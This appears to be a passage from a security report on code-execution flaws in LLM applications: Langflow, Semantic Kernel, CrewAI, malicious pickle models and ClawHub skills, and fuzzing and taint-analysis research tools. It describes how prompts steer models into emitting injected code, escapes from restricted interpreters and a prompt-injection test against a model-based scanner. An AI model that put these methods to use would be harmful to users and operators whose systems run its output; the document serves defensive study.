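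### Langflow: checking code by running it

Langflow is a visual tool for building agents by connecting components, whose Python code users can edit. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that let anyone on the internet run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Sunkavally's employer, the security company Horizon3.ai, reported the flaw in February 2025.

The server had a web address, `/api/v1/validate/code`, for checking whether a user's Python was valid. It picked out the import statements and function definitions and ran each definition with `exec`. Defining a function does not run its body, but Python does evaluate some parts of the definition immediately, such as the default values of arguments. If a default value is `1+1`, Python calculates the sum even if nobody ever calls the function. An attacker could put any other expression there, and the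 server would evaluate it.

This attack did not involve a model, so Langflow would have been just as vulnerable without one connected, and changing a prompt could not have helped.

Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, by requiring a login at that address. Logged-in users could still run code on the server, which Langflow allows by design. Sunkavally therefore considers several earlier reports of remote code execution in Langflow questionable, because they assumed that the attacker had logged in or that the operator had turned authentication off.

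That argument depends on the login keeping strangers out. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* notes that Langflow has automatic login switched on by default. According to CraftedSignal, a threat intelligence feed, this feature gave unauthenticated visitors an administrator's token, which they could use to reach the code-checking address in versions up to 1.10.0. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* covers the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-0770. In version 1.10.1, the developers removed the call to `exec`. The server now only compiles the code, which detects syntax errors without evaluating anything. They also added a test that checks that values inside a definition no longer run.

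Langflow had the same flaw. Its assistant could generate new components for users, and the server ran the model's code while "validating" each one. Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* explains that an attacker needed access to the assistant and a prompt that made the model write malicious code. NVD's *CVE-2026-33873 Detail* lists version 1.9.0 as the fix.

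### How attackers used Langflow

A working exploit for CVE-2025-3248 was public by 9 April 2025, when Sunkavally counted more than 500 Langflow servers exposed to the internet. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May and set a 26 May deadline for action. The NVD entry does not describe the exploitation.

Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes how attackers used the flaw to spread a botnet, a group of infected machines that an attacker controls together. The attackers first collected the addresses of exposed Langflow servers and used the public exploit to open a remote shell. They then ran commands to find out which account Langflow was using, how the network was set up and what the server's environment variables contained. Programs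 often keep passwords and API keys in these variables. Finally, the attackers downloaded a script that installed the Flodrix malware, which can receive commands and flood other computers with traffic.

In the infections Trend Micro observed, the script started Flodrix with an invalid setting. The malware contacted its control server, then stopped and deleted itself. Trend Micro thinks the attackers were finding out which servers could run it and which were worth infecting later. The evidence shows that attackers broke in and gained remote access, but not that these servers joined attacks on others. Deleting Flodrix would not have undone the damage, because the attackers had already been able to copy the keys.

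Attackers' interest in Langflow has grown since then. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, lists twelve Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited by August 2026, up from one at the end of 2025. VulnCheck set up real but deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts against three of the flaws. The count measures attackers' activity, not the number of companies harmed. One intruder collected credentials and installed a remote-access tool. Another got in through CVE-2025-3248, a year after the fix, then mined cryptocurrency, turned off the server's audit log and connected to another machine.

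### Restricted interpreters

An application that must run generated code can try to forbid the dangerous parts of the language. LoLLMs did this for its calculator by removing Python's built-in functions and allowing only those from the mathematics module. Reiner's expression got around the restriction because every value in Python, even an empty list, gives access to its type, and through that type to other classes already loaded in the program. One of these classes can load more modules, including the one that runs system commands.

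Microsoft's framework, Semantic Kernel, had much the same flaw, CVE-2026-26030, which Microsoft (2026) demonstrated with an agent that found hotels. When a user asked about Paris, the model called a search function with the city's name. The framework pasted that name between quotation marks in a short Python expression, then used `eval` to run the expression as a filter. An apostrophe in the name, as in L'Aquila, would end the quoted text early. An attacker could exploit this by making the model supply a "city" that ended the text and continued with code.

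The developers had foreseen this, so they removed the built-in functions and added a blocklist of dangerous names. The researchers found that the list omitted several names useful to an attacker, and they launched the Windows calculator with a single prompt. The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, replaces the blocklist with a list of permitted operations, such as comparisons, simple logic and arithmetic.

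A list of permitted operations works well for a hotel filter, which needs only a few language features. The filter doesn't even need generated code, because ordinary code can compare each hotel's city with the model's text. Charts are harder because Plotly code may call many functions. A developer could instead have the model choose a chart type and columns from a fixed list, then draw the chart with prewritten code. This would cover most ordinary business charts, but not unusual ones.

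### Containers

A container lets the code use all of Python but separates it from the rest of the machine. How much this helps depends on what else is in the container. Langflow often runs entirely inside one, so an attacker who breaks in may not need to escape, because they already have access to whatever Langflow uses. Resecurity lists API keys for model providers, database passwords, cloud credentials and service tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers.

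Running generated code separately from the main application and its keys is safer. A container that draws charts needs the table and Plotly, but not the model key or the database password. An attacker could still read the table and produce a misleading chart. A chart returned as HTML could also carry script, so the application must treat it as untrusted.

Two disclosures from 2026 show how this separation can fail. Semantic Kernel could run Python in an isolated cloud container and had a function for copying files from the container to the agent's computer. A developer had accidentally made this function available to the model, which could choose where to save the file. Microsoft's researchers got the model to write a script in the container and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, so that it would run the next time the user logged in. The attack, which exploited CVE-2026-25592, required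 no weakness in the container. Microsoft removed the model's access to the function and added optional checks on file locations for developers who call it themselves.

The other case is CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) explains that CrewAI normally ran generated code in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, it switched to a restricted Python interpreter that an attacker could escape. The vendor had documented the switch but acknowledged that users might not notice it. Refusing to run the code would be safer. CrewAI at first planned to block more modules and consider refusing to run code without Docker, but by May 2026 it had removed the code tool and was sending users to outside sandbox services.

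Leaving isolation to the developer keeps a framework easy to install, but some developers will not set up the isolation. The *Privacy & Security* documentation for PandasAI, another library that runs Python written by a model, also describes its sandbox as optional.

### Limits on outgoing connections

Much of what the attackers did on Langflow servers required outbound network connections. An operator can restrict these, but an application that uses an online model still has to reach the model provider. The table assumes that the application runs in a single container and is allowed to contact only the model provider and its own database.

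| What the attacker tries | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|
| Open a reverse shell | Blocks the connection to the attacker |
| Download malware such as Flodrix | Blocks the download |
| Ask the cloud provider's internal metadata service for temporary credentials | Blocks it only if the rule also covers internal addresses |
| Read an API key and return it in the server's reply | No effect |
| Query the application's database | No effect, because the application needs this connection |

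Sunkavally's attack could work as the fourth row describes. The submitted code deliberately caused an error containing the data, and Langflow included the error message in its normal response, which a rule about outgoing connections would not block. In Sunkavally's example, the message revealed the administrator's username and password.

If generated code runs in its own container with no keys, the operator can usually block its network access completely. The code then cannot install a missing package or fetch current exchange rates for a chart, so the developer has to provide these in advance.

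NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes running the code in the user's browser instead of on the server. Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the browser, supports Plotly, so the browser can draw the chart. The code then can't access the server's files and keys, and the company needs less computing power. But the code would need a separate origin, as DeepSeek's previews of model-written web pages do.

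## Malicious model files on Hugging Face, 2025 and 2026

Vanna and Langflow ran code that a model or a user had written. A model file can also contain code, which runs when someone loads the model. Attackers have uploaded such files to Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Nearly all of these files use pickle, the Python format for saving objects.

### Why loading a file can run code

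A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine its answers. To share a model, a developer has to save these weights and enough information to rebuild the Python objects that hold them. Python's pickle format stores all this as a list of instructions, which Python follows in order when someone loads the file. Most of the instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but others make Python import a function and call it.

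Legitimate models need function calls too. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe a library whose saved models name a function that reads the weights from a separate file. Python calls the function during loading and puts the result into the model. But pickle lets the file's author name almost any function. If the file names `print` and supplies the word "hello", loading it displays "hello" on the screen. If it names a function that runs system commands, the author can do whatever the user's account permits, even if the file contains no working model.

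Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. A patch can't simply remove it, because pickle needs function calls to rebuild complicated objects.

### Two models with reverse shells, February 2025

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells, each written to connect to a fixed address. Hugging Face's scanning had not marked either model as unsafe.

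The code for the reverse shell came at the start of the file, and the data after it was corrupt. Python runs a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so it would have started the shell and then reported an error. A user might have concluded that the download was faulty. ReversingLabs confirmed this order of events with a harmless file that wrote text to disk and then failed to load. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, reported an error when it reached the corrupt data but did not warn about the function that would already have run.

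The files were also compressed as 7z archives instead of the ZIP archives normally used by PyTorch, the machine-learning library they were made for. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The format also made the files less dangerous, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them and a victim would have had to unpack them first.

ReversingLabs says the models "look more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method". The awkward compression and the uploaders' failure to imitate a popular model support this view. ReversingLabs reports no victims. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* names the researcher as Karlo Zanki and calls the malicious code "web shells". That term normally means a script planted on a web server, but this code would have run on the computer of whoever loaded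 the file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to find threats in corrupt files. ReversingLabs does not state how long the models had been available before then.

### A file posing as Qwen2, March 2026

A file uploaded a year later was easier to load because standard tools would open it without any unpacking. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a report dated 30 March, describes the file, a reverse shell in a repository whose settings identified its contents as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The file had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. At 10.2 KB, it was far too small to hold the model described in the settings, whose real weights would take up about 300 MB, according to the report.

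None of Hugging Face's scanners had issued a warning. The report counts this as a failure by every scanner, but some results were still marked "Queued", so those scanners had not finished. The rest were marked "No issue". According to the report, there were no warnings because the file used an old PyTorch packaging format that the scanners could not read.

The report names no author, but it is almost certainly by Hala Ali of Virginia Commonwealth University. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another malicious model on the same website, and Ali later included the Qwen2 case in a paper with Andrew Case. That paper, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), gives the same three days and 108 downloads, so it is not independent confirmation. No other researcher seems to have published an analysis of the file. Hugging Face's removal of the repository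 fits Ali's account, but the report is also the source for the removal.

There may have been fewer than 108 victims, because some of the 108 downloads may have come from automated systems, and the reverse shell would have worked only if someone loaded the file while the attacker's server was listening. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has also by default blocked calls to functions outside a short approved list, which would probably have protected users who had updated and kept the default.

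The uploader's aim is also unclear. The organisation's name included the word "Testing", and twelve changes to the repository in two days suggest that someone was still adjusting the file. But the shell pointed to a real server, rented from Amazon in Singapore, and the false Qwen2 settings would have served little purpose in a private experiment.

Other files were more clearly malicious. The model that Ali reported in May 2026 collected information about the computer, read environment variables and contacted outside servers. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes several malicious files from one Hugging Face account. At least one downloaded a program built with VShell, a remote-access tool that can run commands and transfer files. Hugging Face had flagged the files Rapid7 described and the second model Ali reported, but people could still download that model when Ali reported it. Users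 can miss or ignore such a warning, and a program that fetches models automatically may not show it to anyone.

Malicious model files are rare on Hugging Face. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. Ali and Case single out only two as real-world malware, so many of the others were presumably tests or demonstrations.

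### How a scanner reads a file without running it

A scanner can list the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. It checks the names of the functions the file would import against a list. ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions and flags any file that would import one. Fickling uses a list of allowed functions and flags everything else. Picklescan uses both kinds of list.

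A scanner that checks for forbidden functions will miss any dangerous function that is not on its list. Using a list of allowed functions instead causes false alarms for every harmless function the developers did not think of. Researchers have repeatedly evaded the common scanners.

A function's name is also weak evidence of what a file will do. Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. YOLO image-recognition models use it during loading to find one of their own components, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in them. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` normally.

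The "Safe" label can also be wrong. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious files in the Skops format that were labeled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported it. If the label had accurately been "Not scanned", users would have known that they still had to decide whether to trust the files.

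In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious pickle files without a list of dangerous functions. They measured the proportion of each type of pickle instruction in files labelled harmless or malicious, and trained the classifiers on those proportions. This method can catch an attack that uses an unlisted function, but it depends on new files resembling the training examples. They have not yet tested it on files designed to imitate the proportions found in legitimate ones.

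A restricted loader blocks calls to any function that is not on its list while the file is loading. A user can investigate a scanner's false alarm and load the model anyway, but if a restricted loader wrongly blocks a function the model needs, the model doesn't work. PyTorch's built-in loader has one default list for all models. PickleBall, developed by Kellas and colleagues, uses a machine-learning library's source code to create a separate list for that library's models.

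### How often they are wrong

Kellas and colleagues assembled a collection of 252 legitimate pickle files and 84 labelled malicious, which other researchers have since reused. In the table, the results for ModelScan and the two loaders come from Kellas and colleagues, and those for Picklescan and Fickling come from Ali and Case. The classifier's results come from Ohayon and colleagues, who trained it on other files and counted the files in the collection slightly differently.

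| Method | Malicious files missed | Legitimate files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden functions (ModelScan) | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| Combined lists (Picklescan) | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| Allowed functions (Fickling) | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Learned classifier (SafePickle) | 7% | 39% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | None | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall's restricted loader | None | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

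The scanners' results depend heavily on how researchers run them and count errors. Fickling did badly here partly because it could not read PyTorch's archives. On a larger collection, Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of malicious files but flagged 99.5% of harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall collection, while Kellas and colleagues report that it flagged 16. The two studies used different versions of ModelScan, and how a study counts error messages may matter as much as which scanner it uses.

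Files that scanners cannot read are a particular problem. Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Picklescan missed none of the malicious files it could read, but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan missed 8.4% of the malicious files and flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones, but could not read about a fifth of the whole collection. These error rates exclude unread files, which is reasonable for judging how well a scanner classifies, but a user could still load a malicious file that the scanner had failed to open.

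Ali and Case found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious was harmless, as did Qin and colleagues, so a tool that flagged all 84 had one false positive.

Ohayon and colleagues' main result also needs correcting. They report an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 90% for their classifier on their own data, against at most 63% for existing scanners. But the classifier's published detection rates match 90% only if its score is averaged over harmless and malicious files, while the scanners' scores cover malicious files alone. Calculated for malicious files alone, the classifier's score is about 82%, which is still better than the scanners' scores. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar files, as the table shows.

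ModelScan detected 29% of the 41 malicious files that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, Picklescan detected 56%, and Fickling detected 80%. ModelAudit, a commercial company's scanner, detected the most, at 93%. These rates may be too high because Ali and Case found the 41 files with their own detector, so the comparison leaves out any malicious files that detector missed.

### Watching what a file does

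Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, loads each model in a process and monitors the system calls that process makes. It raised no false alarms on the 252 legitimate files but missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious. Of those 37, 23 did nothing harmful when run, and 16 of the 23 only printed a message. Whether the 23 count as misses depends on whether the detector is meant to catch only harmful behaviour or any file whose author has put arbitrary code in it. A platform may want to remove such files even when the code does no damage.

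Nine of the other misses are harder to excuse, because a file that does nothing in one environment may still be dangerous in another. Four of these files were written for Windows, and five needed software that the test machine didn't have. Ali and Case detected those five after installing it.

DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, simulates loading a model file without calling any suspicious function. It then uses a language model to classify the file's use of each such function as normal loading or an attack. DITTO can therefore accept `getattr` in a YOLO model and reject it elsewhere. On average over three runs, it missed none of the 92 malicious files and flagged seven of the 959 harmless ones. It took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners.

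DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model judges the files. It missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no harm, and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Qin and colleagues also built the test collection, which includes the 21 mislabelled files that helped motivate DITTO's design, so DITTO might perform worse in an independent test.

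DITTO is itself an LLM-based application that reads untrusted text, so a malicious file could contain a prompt injection. Qin and colleagues tried one that told the model to ignore warnings, and DITTO still identified the attack. They call this test preliminary and say a more sophisticated injection might succeed.

### Restricted loaders and formats that hold only numbers

The restricted loaders blocked every malicious file in the PickleBall collection, but they also blocked many legitimate models. PyTorch's loader could not open any of the 51 models in one YOLO family, and PickleBall opened only 15 of them. Kellas and colleagues chose the collection to cover a range of libraries, so such failures are probably more common in it than in ordinary use. In their survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch's loader would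 not open.

That is still enough to tempt developers to turn the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables it in its own loading function because its models need functions that PyTorch does not allow. Its users may never learn that PyTorch's default no longer applies. Users can instead add functions to PyTorch's list, but they must decide which ones are safe. PickleBall opened 17 of the 18 Flair models. In theory, an attacker could combine permitted functions to do something harmful, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on models.

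Formats that cannot call functions are safer. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weight values, and independent auditors have reviewed its security. Because the file contains no code, the user's software must already include the code that defines the model's architecture. This is easy for a well-known design that an established library supports, but less convenient for an unusual one. If the user has to download that code from whoever uploaded the weights, the format offers little protection, because the uploader's code will run anyway.

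Pickle remains common, though how common depends on which files or repositories are counted. Kellas and colleagues reported that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the second study covers only new repositories, it suggests that developers of popular new models are moving away from pickle, but it doesn't show that the old files have gone. Among uploads of all kinds, Ohayon and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million pickle files over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 Safetensors files.

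Many repositories offer both Safetensors and pickle files, often keeping the pickle copy for older software, so users should check which file their program loads. If there is no Safetensors version, a restricted loader is the next best choice. Users should not turn that loader off just because a scanner labels a file "safe". If a model won't load with the restricted loader, they should load it in a sandbox that contains no passwords or keys.

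### The add-ons on ClawHub

Attackers have also uploaded malicious add-ons for AI agents to the sites where people share them. Users of the agent OpenClaw can download add-ons called "skills" from a public registry, ClawHub. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones.

Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, but the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributes 335 of the skills to a single campaign. These skills posed as software such as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and updaters, and included instructions to first install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware.

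On a Mac, the program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, documents and the keys people use to log in to other computers. The attacker might then use the stolen passwords and keys to get into the victim's accounts or other machines, but Koi does not describe Atomic Stealer as giving the attacker continuing control of the Mac. Koi describes the Windows program as a trojan that could record keystrokes, and elsewhere as an "infostealer". Neither description establishes that an attacker could run commands on the computer.

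The other six skills worked differently:

- **Two contained a backdoor.** It was hidden in otherwise working code for searching a prediction market, and ran when the agent performed a search. When Koi contacted the attacker's server, it returned a command for opening a reverse shell.
- **Three told users to install a fake login tool.** Koi lists them separately, but their Mac download came from the same server address as the main campaign's, so the same people may have been responsible.
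- **One stole the agent's configuration file.** It was disguised as a weather tool, and the file could contain keys for other services.

Only two of the 341 skills clearly provided remote access, based on Koi's evidence. The rest could still do serious harm, especially to people who kept savings in a cryptocurrency wallet.

These findings have more independent support than the Qwen2 report. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills spreading Atomic Stealer. Unit 42 also cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. Koi's first count works out to 12%. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its first count, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. If Koi had scanned them all by then, the malicious share had fallen to about 8%.

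The main campaign relied on users to follow the installation instructions, like the fake security check that targeted people looking for ChatGPT, so it did not need the automatic execution that makes pickle dangerous. A scanner that examined only the skill's own code could have missed the malware, because the user downloaded it from another site. Running OpenClaw in a sandbox would not have protected someone who pasted the command into their own terminal. It might have limited the two backdoors, which ran as part of the skill, if the sandbox kept the agent away from the user's files and blocked connections to unknown servers.

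## Four research tools that search application code for these flaws

Scanners for downloaded model files do not check a developer's own code, which is where the flaws in Vanna.AI and LangChain were. Between 2024 and 2026, four groups of researchers each published a tool that searches an application's code for ways a stranger's prompt could reach an operation such as `eval`. LLMSmith and TaintP2X find these paths by analyzing the code, while AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer also run the application and try to trigger the flaw.

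### Two ways to test a calculator

Suppose an agent's only tool is a calculator, and a user asks it for 1+1. The model replies with a short JSON message that names the calculator and contains the text `1+1`. The program passes that text to Python's `eval`, which returns 2. The agent is unsafe because `eval` would run any other Python code in place of the sum. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same example to introduce AgentFuzz.

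Taint analysis can find this flaw without running the program. The analyser marks data from a source, here the model's reply, as tainted and follows it through the code. The program stores the reply in a variable, extracts the sum and passes it to the calculator, which passes it to `eval`. The analyser reports this as a path from a source to a sink. Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, the documentation for a Python taint analyser, explains that users define what counts as a source. If nobody has listed the model's reply as a source, the analyser treats it as ordinary data and reports nothing.

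If the developer makes the calculator reject everything except digits and plus signs, the path to `eval` still exists but is harmless. An analyser that doesn't recognise the check raises a false alarm. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes another analyser for agent code, which keeps the warning when data passes through a recognised check but multiplies the warning's confidence score by 0.20.

An analyser can also miss a real path. Agents often choose a tool while running, so the code may only contain an instruction to run whichever tool the model named, with no mention of the calculator. Programmers call this an indirect call, and the analyser may fail to connect it to the calculator's code.

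Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for unsafe behaviour. A fuzzer could ask this agent for various sums and check whether text from its prompts reaches `eval`. It could then replace the sum with a harmless instruction to print 1 and check whether Python runs it. This check for whether the attack succeeded is called the oracle. If the attack succeeds, the developer gets a prompt that reproduces the flaw, which is more convincing than a path through the code. But the fuzzer finds nothing if none of its prompts leads the model to call the calculator.

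Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. If a program has 16 flaws and a tool makes 10 reports, 8 of which are real flaws, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Researchers can measure precision by checking the reports. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program.

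### Following calls back from `exec`

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMSmith, the oldest of the four tools. Tong Liu, the paper's first author, found Vanna's flaw independently of JFrog.

LLMSmith works backward from the sink, the call that runs code or starts another program. It searches for files that mention `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess.run` and identifies the function that makes the call. It then finds that function's callers, and repeats this until it reaches a function meant for application developers. In LangChain, one such chain of calls leads from a function that creates an agent for answering questions about a table to the `exec` in the Python tool.

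LLMSmith falls short of a full taint analysis because it follows function calls but not data. A chain of calls shows that one function can lead to `exec`, but the user's text may never reach it, so the researchers checked each chain by hand. Following only calls saved a lot of time. LLMSmith processed 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds, while PyCG, the program it uses to map calls, exceeded the one-hour limit on four of them when used alone.

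LLMSmith found 51 chains, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code, for a precision of 86%. One of the other seven was a tracing error. The rest were real chains that an attacker could not use, for example because the user did not control the text that reached the sink.

Several chains can lead to the same flaw, and the researchers counted 20 flaws. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. According to the paper's summary, the 20 flaws were in 11 frameworks, but the detailed results list none for AutoGPT, which ran generated code in a Docker container.

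Attackers could trigger 17 of the flaws with a prompt. One of the remaining three was at `/api/v1/validate/code`, the Langflow endpoint that attackers used to break into servers in 2025. The paper came out in October 2024, four months before Horizon3.ai reported a flaw at that endpoint.

The researchers also tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use vulnerable frameworks. (This count is separate from the 51 chains.) They first asked each application for a simple calculation. Because a model can invent a plausible result for code that never ran, they next asked for results that a model could hardly guess, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. They tried system commands only after these tests.

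The researchers exploited 17 of the applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. Fourteen allowed a reverse shell. The attacks succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications whose code was public, but on only three of the 27 others.

One in three is a poor estimate of how many LLM-based applications are vulnerable. The researchers looked for applications likely to have these flaws, which makes the figure too high. But 13 of the 51 did not work properly and ten could not run code at all, which lowers it. Two applications were protected because they ran the model's code in the user's browser, as NVIDIA later recommended.

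### Aiming a prompt at one function

AgentFuzz first chooses a sink, then tries to write a prompt that reaches it. Its developers call this directed greybox fuzzing, where "greybox" means the fuzzer uses some information from inside the running program.

AgentFuzz lists every call to a sink in the code, then traces the calls backwards and collects the names of the functions and classes along the way. A language model uses these names to write a first prompt. For example, if `eval` is inside something called "calculator", the prompt asks the agent to calculate a sum. This works because developers tend to give tools descriptive names, which also help the agent's own model choose between them.

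AgentFuzz runs the prompt, records which functions the agent used, and gives the prompt a score:

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target. D is 1 divided by the number of steps left between the program and the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same prompt or chain, so that it tries others too. AgentFuzz then revises the prompt with the highest score.

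The language model's mark, S, can add up to five points to the score, but distance, D, can add only half a point. Distance helps little by itself. AgentFuzz found 26 flaws when Liu, Zhang and colleagues made it choose prompts at random, 27 when it used distance without the language model's mark, and 34 with the full score.

AgentFuzz has two ways to revise a prompt, one of which is to have a language model reword it. It did this for an agent in which only one of three search tools contained `eval`. That tool checked the user's permissions, but the prompt asked for a search without mentioning them, so the agent's model chose the wrong tool.

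Even the right tool ran no code unless its input contained the text `source_doc`. AgentFuzz can find such a condition by comparing the route the program took with the route to the sink. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values that meet given conditions, to work out an input that would pass, and replaces the words in the prompt that supplied the old input. Once the prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless marker and checks whether the marker arrives there as code.

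The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. Thirteen were code injection, five command injection, four SQL injection and two template injection. The other ten were server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, perhaps inside the company's own network. Model fees averaged at most $6.90 per agent.

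The model might let a harmless marker through but refuse a real attack, so the researchers tried real attacks by hand and found that all 34 flaws were exploitable. Twenty of the attacks needed no prompt-injection wording to overcome the model's objections or the developer's instructions.

All 34 of AgentFuzz's reports were correct, a precision of 100%. The paper also gives a recall of 97% (34 of 35), but the list of 35 flaws came mainly from AgentFuzz itself. The researchers combined its findings with LLMSmith's on the same agents, and LLMSmith had found nothing that AgentFuzz missed. They presumably found the 35th flaw by hand.

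That manual check allows a rougher but more independent estimate of AgentFuzz's recall. The agents called sinks in 828 places, and AgentFuzz reported nothing at about 794 of them. The researchers examined 83 of these, chosen at random, and found one real flaw. If the rest had flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws and its recall was about 78%. Because this estimate rests on a single flaw, the number missed could plausibly be anything from one to about 50, which would put the recall between 40% and 97%.

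AgentFuzz tries to trigger each flaw with a single prompt, so it missed one in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text and ran it only after a second message in the same chat.

LLMSmith made 342 reports on these 20 agents, and only ten were correct. That is a precision of 2.9%, compared with 86% in its developers' test. The two tests were very different. In the developers' test, LLMSmith examined frameworks, and many of the functions it looked at existed to run code written by a model. An ordinary agent may call `eval` for many reasons, often with text that the user can't control or that the program has already checked.

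LLMSmith's recall of ten out of 35 also understates how well it finds flaws whose sinks are on its list. It missed 16 flaws because their sinks were not listed. The short list had no sinks for SSRF, SQL or template flaws, and AgentFuzz found exactly 16 flaws of those kinds. If those are the 16 that LLMSmith missed for this reason, it found ten of the other 19.

### The model's reply as a source

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies full taint analysis to the same problem, using Pysa to trace the data. The name is short for "Prompt-to-Anything Injection", because the result of an attack depends on which sink the model's reply reaches.

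TaintP2X starts with a list of 97 functions that Python programs use to call a model, and treats their results as untrusted. Developers often wrap these calls in their own functions, which no standard list could include, so TaintP2X uses a language model to read the code around each call and add those functions to the list. It then traces data forwards from the listed functions and backwards from 236 sinks, and looks for places where the two traces meet.

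This produces many false alarms, so a language model reviews each path. It rejects paths where the prompt is fixed text that users can't influence and paths where the program properly checks the reply before using it. He and colleagues measured the effect of each step on 4,772 open-source projects. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Steps used | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
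|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from the standard list | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| Adding developers' own functions | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| Adding a review of the checks on each path | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Adding a review of who controls the prompt | 78 | 36 | 68% |

The two reviews almost double the precision, but nearly a third of the final reports are still wrong. The reviews also remove 17 of the 95 real findings. The paper reports only four missed flaws at the last step, apparently because its total of real flaws is not the same throughout.

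The main result is 101 paths in 75 projects. Of these, 74 led to code or command injection, 15 to files, nine to SSRF, two to email and one to an SQL database. These numbers differ slightly from the last row of the table, and the paper does not explain why.

The researchers reported 40 problems to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of the paper. Seven out of 40 is not a measure of precision, because a developer who doesn't reply hasn't rejected the report. The researchers held back other findings because the projects had already documented the behaviour, the effect was minor, or the code was only a test or demonstration. Some of the 101 paths are therefore real but pose little danger.

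One flaw that could be dangerous was in gpt-engineer, an agent that edits a user's code. The program tried to confine edits to one folder by adding the folder's name to the front of any path the model chose, but a path can include steps back up to the parent folder. The researchers wrote a prompt that made the agent create a harmless file outside the permitted folder. The program should have worked out where the complete path led before deciding whether to allow it.

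### When several tools handle the data

An agent may also pass data from one tool to another. For example, if a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, the agent might search the web, download a file, save it and run it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that runs on the user's machine. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that testing tools one at a time is not enough.

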